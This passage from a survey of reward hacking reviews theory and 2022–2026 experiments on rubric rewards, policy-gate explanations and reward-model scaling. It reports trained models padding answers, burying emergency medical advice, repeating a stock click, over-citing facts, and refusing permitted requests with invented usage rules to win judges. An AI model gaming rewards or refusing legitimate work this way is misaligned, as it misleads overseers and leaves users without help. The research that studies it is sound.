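Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers cannot safely use a reward for a narrow task as a stand-in for broad human values, because the two will almost always form a hackable pair. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes but doesn't assume diminishing returns. It also proves less, since it shows only that the two rewards rank some policies in opposite orders, not that optimizing the proxy makes people worse off. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization, or using methods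 that do not optimize a reward, such as imitation learning. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

In later theory, too, the outcome depends on more than the proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies when an agent with catastrophic values can get past an alignment technique, and the conditions it gives depend on the true value function and the technique's accuracy.

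### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, "arguably too strict", and that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. With the true reward (1, 1.5, 3) and the proxy (1, 1, 1), only one of the 28 comparisons between the eight lists is reversed. A robot that fully maximizes the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The reversal matters if, for example, the battery lasts only long enough for either the kitchen or the other two rooms. The paper also reports that five of nine earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, which used deliberately imperfect proxies, led to hacking.

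The definition also counts reversals of any size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes a tolerance ε for inaccurate models of the environment. A reversal then counts only if both differences exceed ε. The same idea works for rewards. When the designer rounds (1, 1.5, 2) to (1, 1, 1), the worst reversal has a difference of 0.4 under each reward. Rounding to (1, 1.5, 1.99) allows a difference of at most 0.005. Both pairs are hackable, but most designers would accept the second.

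The symmetry of the definition is another weakness. A complex behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward makes a pair hackable, although training is unlikely to find it. The paper's example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviours of this kind are more worrying because they could appear early in training and make the proxy look trustworthy, after which further optimization would lower the true reward.

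*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. The paper compares a policy's value with two reference values. The first is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the second, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a city in Minecraft being replaced by random blocks. If these values are 100 and 0 and the best possible is 150, a policy worth 120 is imperfect but beneficial, one worth 99 is slightly harmful, and one worth 10 has destroyed most of the value people already had. A hackable proxy could lead to any of these three policies.

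Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive". Their own definition uses a base policy as the benchmark but still depends on the true reward. Correlation between the two rewards doesn't determine whether the proxy can be exploited, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the rewards can differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing departures from the base policy's visit counts guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty can be. The two rewards can still rank some pairs of policies close to the base policy in opposite orders, so an agent may improve on the base policy even though its proxy is hackable.

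Theorem 1 may also not apply exactly to trained neural networks. A network with fewer parameters than action probabilities can represent only a lower-dimensional subset of the stochastic policies, which does not contain the open set that Theorem 1 requires. For such infinite sets, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a nontrivial simplification and one where an attempted simplification reverses a ranking, but they give no general rule. Their results also assume finitely many states and actions.

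### Whether simplicity predicts how often hacking happens

Defenders of simple rewards can accept all of these theorems and still argue that simpler proxies are hacked less often in practice. For instance, a reward model with too much capacity for its training data might be further from the true reward than a smaller model. Simplicity would then be useful evidence about the pair, though not enough to determine whether the pair is hackable. Testing this requires experiments, such as those that measure the gap between a proxy and a gold reward.

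Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as optimization of a proxy increases. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to create proxies at different distances from the true reward. By Theorem 1, every proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable over all stochastic policies, unless one of the two rewards is trivial. Yet the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs.

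"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measures the distance between a proxy and the true reward as an angle, after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping. An angle of zero means the two rewards are equivalent. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first too. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Larger angles make this more likely.

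In a follow-up with random environments, the size of the drop had a correlation of 0.29 with the angle between the rewards and an absolute correlation of 0.09 with their sparsity. The angle therefore explained about 8 percent of the variation, and sparsity less than 1 percent. When the policies are deterministic, the angle does not determine whether a pair is hackable. In the three-room example, the safe pair (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) is 35 degrees apart, while the hackable pair (1, 1.5, 3) and (1, 1, 1) is only 25 degrees apart.

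Karwowski and colleagues also used the angle to decide when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, their rule stops training before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. It prevented every drop in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. To use the rule, a designer needs an estimate of how far the proxy is from the true reward, and cannot get one by inspecting the proxy alone.

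The weak result for sparsity is limited evidence for or against simple rewards. The rewards were random, whereas designers choose a proxy because they expect it to track what they want. The experiment also set the same share of values to zero in both rewards it mixed, so it did not test the case where a designer replaces a dense true reward with a sparse proxy.

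## Evidence on adding terms and making rewards denser

Karwowski and colleagues used random rewards, so their results don't show whether deliberately adding a term to a real reward would close a loophole or open one. Recent experiments on language models test this more directly. Several use rubrics, which often have 20 or 30 criteria and let researchers change how the criteria count without rewording them.

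### Gains on the listed criteria, losses elsewhere

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum. When every weight is positive, its formula is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Each s is 1 if a judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical and science questions. Three leading models then compared its medical answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. A strong judge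 graded the answers in this training run, so these figures don't mainly reflect mistakes in applying the rubrics. Training with a weaker judge added such mistakes and made the overall decline about twice as large.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to the presence of facts, disclaimers or formatting, and only 8.6 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Multiplied by those weights, the gain adds about 13 points to the reward and the loss subtracts about 0.2.

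This fits the omission theorem, with a rubric of many terms as the incomplete reward. But the evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria aimed at specific faults, which would test whether more terms could repair the damage.

### Making up for a missed decision

For medical questions, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how the criteria are added up, not to the criteria themselves. In a weighted sum, meeting several easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The rubric gives a weight of 10 to explaining when to seek emergency care and a weight of 2 to each of ten easy criteria, such as mentioning fluids, for a total weight of 30.

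| Answer | Criteria met | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | emergency advice and two easy ones | 14/30 = 0.47 | 14/30 = 0.47 |
| Padded | nine easy ones | 18/30 = 0.60 | 8/30 = 0.27 |

The last column groups the emergency criterion with the two easy criteria that the short answer meets, and splits the other eight easy criteria into two groups of four. An answer earns a group's total weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The padded answer misses the emergency criterion and one criterion in the last group, so it earns credit for only one group. Grouping reduces compensation but doesn't eliminate it, because the group scores are still added together. If the padded answer met all ten easy criteria, it would earn 16/30 and outscore the short answer again.

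*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this with medical rubrics on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It reports two scores, both judged by a language model. Coverage uses detailed criteria written for each question in HealthBench. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were never used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. The figures for trained models are averages of three runs.

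| Reward used in training | Units scored | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | usually 20–30 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | usually 20–30 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | somewhat fewer | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 2–5 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 1 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
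| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 2–5 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rewritten group with a failure clause | 1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |

A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group of criteria fail. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

The explanation doesn't fully account for the row with new weights, where tripling the weight of critical criteria made no difference. In the fever example, the same change would be enough to put the short answer ahead, by 0.68 to 0.36. A likely reason is that a policy can include the critical advice but bury it in padding, and a weighted sum rewards both. In one answer, the instruction to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters.

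A test on the model's answers before any training supports this reading. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer could change it. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an extra item lowered the reward by 0.3.

The success of a single overall score also shows that strict groups are not essential. A judge who reads the whole checklist before giving one score may consider padding that no criterion covers. None of the rewards restored appropriateness to the original model's level, although supervised training on example answers raised it to 66.3.

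The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. In separate measurements, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them as groups recovered 7.5. How criteria are combined therefore matters a great deal in medicine, but it doesn't explain every rubric failure.

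### Hiding criteria and taking the lowest score

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but scores only part of the rubric at a time. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a random share of the criteria is hidden at each training step. With mₖ equal to 1 for a visible criterion and 0 for a hidden one, the reward is

R = (sum of mₖwₖsₖ) / (sum of mₖwₖ)

The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The comparison is meaningful only if all answers in a group are scored on the same visible criteria.

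Hiding criteria adds more noise to some comparisons than to others. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 because it meets a criterion of weight 10, and another leads by 10 because it meets ten extra criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, both leads average 5 before rescaling, but the standard deviation of the lead is 5 for the first answer and 1.6 for the second. Training therefore gets a less reliable signal from an advantage that depends on one criterion.

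That should help against a trick that satisfies a single criterion. It could hurt in the fever example, where the emergency advice is one heavy criterion and the padding is spread over many light ones. Yang and colleagues offer the argument about noise only as an intuition.

The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge provided the gold reward, which stands in for the true reward. The table gives the largest model's average gold scores late in training, on medical and research questions outside the training set.

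| Share of criteria hidden | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50 percent | 30.1 | 57.4 |

For the smaller models, the gains ranged from 0 to 5.3 points. Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's gold score fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. In medicine, hiding 60 percent of the criteria left the score 0.5 points below the full rubric's. Most conditions had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

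Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if two criteria express the same requirement, hiding each with a 50 percent chance removes the requirement only 25 percent of the time. Hiding similar criteria together gave better gold scores in both subjects and at every model size. A method that put more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers scored 27.0 in medicine, below the unmodified rubric.

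Each training step uses fewer terms, but every criterion still counts at some point in training. Permanently deleting half of the criteria would let a policy ignore that half altogether, so these results don't show that a shorter rubric is safer.

A designer can also add checks and count only the lowest score. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had a language model delete the content that a criterion required. One judge still gave credit 82.0 percent of the time, and another 69.8 percent. To address this, they score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, then use the lowest of the three scores.

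Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, was 6 to 20.4 percentage points higher after training with the full method than after training with an unchanging judge. The method also revises the rubric, trains on prompts with one fact altered, and adds a separate reward for facts that another model can recover from the answer, so we can't attribute the gain to the lowest-score rule alone.

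### A second check that did not help

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, added terms in stages. Their models looked at an image and a question and had to decide whether to answer or refuse. The first reward scored the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for visual evidence and penalties for invented details. A much larger model then judged what percentage of a 2-billion-parameter model's outputs were reward hacking:

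| Questions | Form only | With answer keywords | With evidence keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| Ambiguous cases | 48.1 | 30.6 | 36.7 |

The first addition closed a loophole, because refusing everything no longer earned the highest reward. The second seems to have opened a smaller one, because a model could name things it had not found in the image. The difference is small on clear cases (2.2 points) but larger on ambiguous ones (6.1 points). On a separate task with charts, a vision-language model replaced the keyword list for checking evidence, and hacking fell. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the results suggest that how reliable an added check is matters more than whether one is added.

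Yao and colleagues call their first reward "outcome-only", but it doesn't check whether the answer is right. Its failure therefore isn't evidence against rewards like DeepSeek's, which compare the final answer with a known solution.

### Partial credit for web actions and rubric groups

The clearest failure of a dense reward comes from Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *WorkForceAgent-R1*. They trained models to carry out office tasks on websites, one action at a time. The reward they call sparse has three terms:

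- 0.1 for the correct format
- 1 for exactly the right action, or 0.1 for the right type of action with the wrong details
- −0.9 for writing anything after the marker that ends the action

A correct action in the correct format earns 1.1, and clicking the wrong button earns 0.2. The reward is sparse only in that it gives little credit for near misses.

They compared it with two denser rewards. One gave credit for how closely the text of the model's action matched the text of the right one. The average reward quickly approached 0.6 and then fluctuated, while the model's responses shrank almost to nothing. The model had learned to repeat a common action from its prompts, `click('a324')`, whatever the task was.

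A reward based on text similarity gives this trick a high score. Suppose the reward is the share of characters that match the right action, `click('a517')`. A wrong click that matches 10 of the 13 characters earns 0.77, although it presses a different button. The sparse reward's second term would give the same click 0.1.

The other dense reward required the right type of action but scored the details by similarity. Under this reward, the model kept writing actions after the end marker. The sparse reward penalizes that behaviour, so if the dense reward lacked this penalty, the two rewards differed in more than density.

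Partial credit made no detectable difference in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. One version scored each rewritten group of medical criteria from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail. Appropriateness was 36.3 with partial credit and 36.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. A judge had to read the whole answer before giving partial credit, whereas in the web experiment a generic click earned most of the available credit.

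A reward can also give too little information. When the medical rubric became a single pass-or-fail group, all the answers had the same score in about two thirds of the sets compared during training. Such sets provide no training signal, which may be why coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

### One exact reward, degraded in seven ways

Most of these experiments use a language model as a stand-in for the true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. The task uses policy gates, programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each gate applies an ordered list of rules to ten facts, such as the user's role, the tool requested and any earlier violations. There are 124,416 possible combinations of facts. A language model receives the rules and the decision, and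 has to explain in two to four sentences which facts led to that decision.

Because the combinations are finite, a program can find every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that stops guaranteeing it if any fact is removed. Precision P is the share of cited facts that belong to at least one such reason. Recall R is the largest share of any one reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward is

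2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. This average, known as the F₁ score, is low if either part is low. If one fact out of ten matters and the model cites all ten, precision is 0.1 and recall is 1, so the explanation scores 0.18. An ordinary average would give it 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven degraded versions of the reward:

- **Outcome only** checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
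- **Sufficiency** checks how far the cited facts guarantee the decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones.
- **Recall only** drops precision.
- **Noise** randomly changes which facts count as cited.
- **Coarse categories** treats related facts as interchangeable, such as three flags describing the data being sent.
- **Outdated rules** uses a rule list with one rule missing.
- **Language-model judge** has a language model identify the cited facts instead of a fixed program.

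A case with three deciding facts shows what dropping precision does:

| Explanation | Exact | Recall only | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the three deciding facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites two of them | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Cites all three and five irrelevant facts | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recall alone reverses the order of the last two explanations. Outcome only makes all three tie.

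Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each degraded reward's "selection error", which is how often it preferred the worse of two test explanations, counting a tie as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each reward and measured its exact reward on 96 cases from gates it had not seen. The model's exact reward before training was 0.731. Where two final values are given, they come from two training runs.

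| Reward used in training | Selection error | Average overrating | Final exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Noise, 5 percent | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15 percent | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30 percent | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
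| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | 0.163 | 0.714 |

Models trained to maximize only sufficiency or only recall hacked the reward by padding. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while it fell under the exact reward. The final model trained on recall alone scored 0.974 on recall but 0.692 on the exact reward. This is the cleanest test here of removing one component, because the rest of the reward stayed the same.

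Checking only the outcome failed in a different way. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the answers in a group usually all scored 1, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The final score of 0.714 is within the measurement error of the starting score. Measured by the share of answers with a nonzero reward, this reward is dense, but it carries almost no information because it hardly ever varies.

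Rewards with coarse categories or outdated rules did little or no harm, although both discard detail. The outdated reward scored one of the final models trained on it at 0.619, compared with 0.875 under the exact reward, but it ranked most explanations correctly. Both rewards are nearly order-preserving simplifications, though each reverses some rankings. One coarse run ended 0.065 below the exact-reward average, slightly more than the 0.05 that Arunkumar and colleagues had set as the limit for a harmless change.

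Noise and the language-model judge do not simplify the reward. The judge adds a language model to the reward's description, yet the single run that used it did as well by the end as the exact reward. Shorter descriptions therefore coincided with serious damage in some cases and almost none in others, while a far longer one did no measurable harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the damage, meaning the final exact reward lost compared with exact training, by the approximate formula

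damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps on which answers received different scores. The factor β was 1.81 for rewards that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207. The measured damage was 0.204. Outcome only fits badly, with a predicted loss of 0.071 and a measured one of 0.158.

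The proposed explanation for the larger factor is that a policy can gain reward by learning bad behaviour that the reward overrates, whereas underrating good behaviour mostly wastes training. The formula was fitted after the first set of runs, so its close match to those runs is not a successful prediction.

A second implementation, with different software and an additional model, supports the ordering but not the numbers. The sufficiency reward caused losses in all ten runs, but they ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. Several planned tests failed to explain the gap. The recall-only reward was again harmful, with a loss of 0.122 compared with 0.083 for sufficiency in the same setting. The outcome-only reward led to losses of 0.019 in one run and 0.094 in another, so a model can still drift after its reward stops providing a learning signal.

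Even the exact formula can fail to reveal padding when there are few irrelevant facts to cite. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on real access policies, some with as few as three facts. The model trained on sufficiency cited nearly everything and had the highest average F₁ score, 0.779, against 0.728 for the untrained model, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Its precision was among the lowest, but a designer who looked only at F₁ would have missed that training had taught it to pad its citations.

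### Sorting the results by measure

Several of these changes affect more than one measure. The table assigns each to the property it tests most directly.

| Property | Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | Remove precision | more hacking |
| Number of terms | Add answer keywords | less hacking |
| Number of terms | Add evidence keywords | slightly more hacking |
| Density | Credit similar-looking web actions | more hacking |
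| Density | Grade rubric groups instead of passing or failing them | no clear difference |
| Combination | Require all criteria in a group | less damage in medicine, little change in science |
| Combination | Hide random criteria at each step | usually a smaller late decline |

Adding a term helped when it removed the advantage of an existing trick, and hurt when the policy could satisfy the new term with another trick. The reweighted medical rubric is further evidence against relying on the number of terms. The reweighting tripled the critical weights and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, which made up nearly a fifth of the list, but appropriateness hardly changed.

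How density affects exploitability seems to depend mainly on how much credit a policy can collect without doing the task. The sparse web reward also gave some partial credit, but too little to make a generic click worthwhile.

The grouped medical rubrics add up only two to five scores, which fits the argument that fewer degrees of freedom leave less to exploit. They also keep every original criterion, so they avoid the harm that the omission theorem predicts when a designer shortens a reward by leaving things out. A reward can therefore have few terms and still cover many requirements, as long as meeting the easy ones doesn't make up for missing the rest.

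## Evidence on the capacity of the reward model

The experiments on rubrics and policy gates mostly changed what a reward counts. Other experiments kept the task the same and changed the network that does the scoring. A more flexible network can represent more of what people want, but it may also contain more hidden errors. Most of these experiments varied the number of parameters, which is easy to measure but is not the same as capacity.

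### Larger proxies in the first scaling laws

Later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A 6-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward, because paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

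They measured optimization by the policy's distance from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy writes, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and then averages over answers. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's gold reward set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

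- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs. Under the second formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

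Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, so the advantage of the larger ones came from a lower β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from capacity alone. The bound for classes with finite VC dimension guarantees an error rate of 5 percent from 90,000 examples only up to a dimension of about 140. Networks with millions of parameters almost certainly exceed that. The bound describes the worst case, so larger proxies can do better without contradicting it.

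The amount of data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of training data. If so, size helps because a larger model makes fewer errors when trained on the same data.

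Enlarging the policy had a different effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it over-optimized by about the same amount. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result next to the finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards. Anyone who claims that scale makes reward hacking better or worse therefore needs to specify whether they mean the scale of the policy or of the reward model.

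Size also helps when there is no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs, and the implicit reward of an answer depends on how much more likely training has made it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The smallest began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. The smallest model's implicit reward also tracked summary length more closely. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, which would make a small reward model easier to exploit with padding. But the policy and the reward model are the same network here, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a larger reward model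 from that of a larger policy.

### What the preference data can support

A larger reward model can't make up for missing data indefinitely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward. Up to constants, it is

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the training data. K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the designers allow.

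The formula comes from a simple selection problem. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve. The best of N random answers then lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a divergence limit of K can do about as well as picking the best of eᴷ answers, which gives the K in the formula. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in the model, give no information about any others. They can therefore help choose among at most 2M answers, which gives the log M. The smaller of the two limits determines how much the policy can improve the true reward.

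With 1,000 comparisons, for example, log M is 6.9. At K = 4, the divergence budget is the limit, and a designer could gain by optimizing harder. At K = 10, the data are the limit, so further optimization mostly gives the policy more chances to exploit the proxy's errors. Adding data helps only slightly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises √(log M) by 40 percent, from 2.53 to 3.55. The upper limit holds however the designers use the comparisons, so it applies to reward models of any size.

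Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the point at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold reward. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation at all three sizes. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for √(log M), so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

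The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so that learning about one answer gives no information about a similar one. Real reward models generalize, and the tests used prompts that the proxies had not seen. The good fit therefore supports the formula as a description, but the theorem does not strictly bound what a real reward model can achieve. The tests also only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training a policy.

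### Larger judges and judges that reason

Many designers now use a language model as the reward model and have it write its judgement as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied such judges in creative writing. Their gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from Reddit votes to predict which of two stories readers preferred. It labelled story pairs for training smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to output a verdict immediately, while reasoning judges reasoned in text first and were trained by reinforcement learning to reach the right verdict.

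Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like it. The gold judge compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as in chess.

Policies trained with larger judges were generally better, even when the judge was larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a rating of 1,507 and the 14-billion-parameter judge to 1,451.

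At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of story pairs. They nevertheless trained worse policies in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
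| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Three of the eight intervals include zero, and none of them accounts for the variation between repeated training runs.

The result may partly reflect the gold judge, which was an answer-only model from the same family as the others and may have shared preferences with the answer-only judges. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the answer-only side in 42, which is close to chance. High ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94 percent of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line.

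*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the reverse. A policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge severely hacked that judge, but a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge earned very high scores from the gold judge, an open-weight reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b.

Those scores came from another kind of hacking. The policy refused the user's request, cited an invented usage rule that the request violated, and added an assessment praising the refusal. GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, also wrongly favored these responses. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached a win rate of about 90 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing. A rising gold reward is therefore weak evidence of safety if the gold judge shares the proxy's weaknesses.

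A difference in training may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and they report that this step was essential. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge wrote no reasoning, so their judges could learn only from its verdicts.

### Accurate judges that train poorly

Designers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Raychev and colleagues tested this practice with copies of one reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. Agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.2 percent for the copy saved after 250 steps to 82.3 percent for the copy saved after 300, but the earlier copy trained the better policy. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among DPO models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no visible relationship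 with the quality of the summaries.

One reason is that accuracy on a fixed test ignores how the policy's answers change during training. Another is that accuracy only measures the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that improvement in training correlates strongly with reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among the policy's own answers, but may not correlate with accuracy alone. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but scores all answers between 0.50 and 0.51 has perfect accuracy, yet a basic training algorithm would learn very slowly from such small differences. The outcome-only reward for policy gates was an extreme case, because nearly every answer received the same score.

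Accuracy still has some value as a coarse guide, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of those studies, judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less made a policy worse, while judges with an accuracy of at least 92 percent improved it.

### A 20-billion-parameter model behind smaller ones

The link between size and robustness is weaker across reward models from different developers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is sound, and the other contains a deliberate flaw, such as a made-up legal authority or a missing caveat. In the pairs on law and compliance, the two answers are nearly the same length on average, so a reward model can't succeed there just by preferring shorter answers.

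| Reward model | Parameters | Sound answer scored higher (%) |
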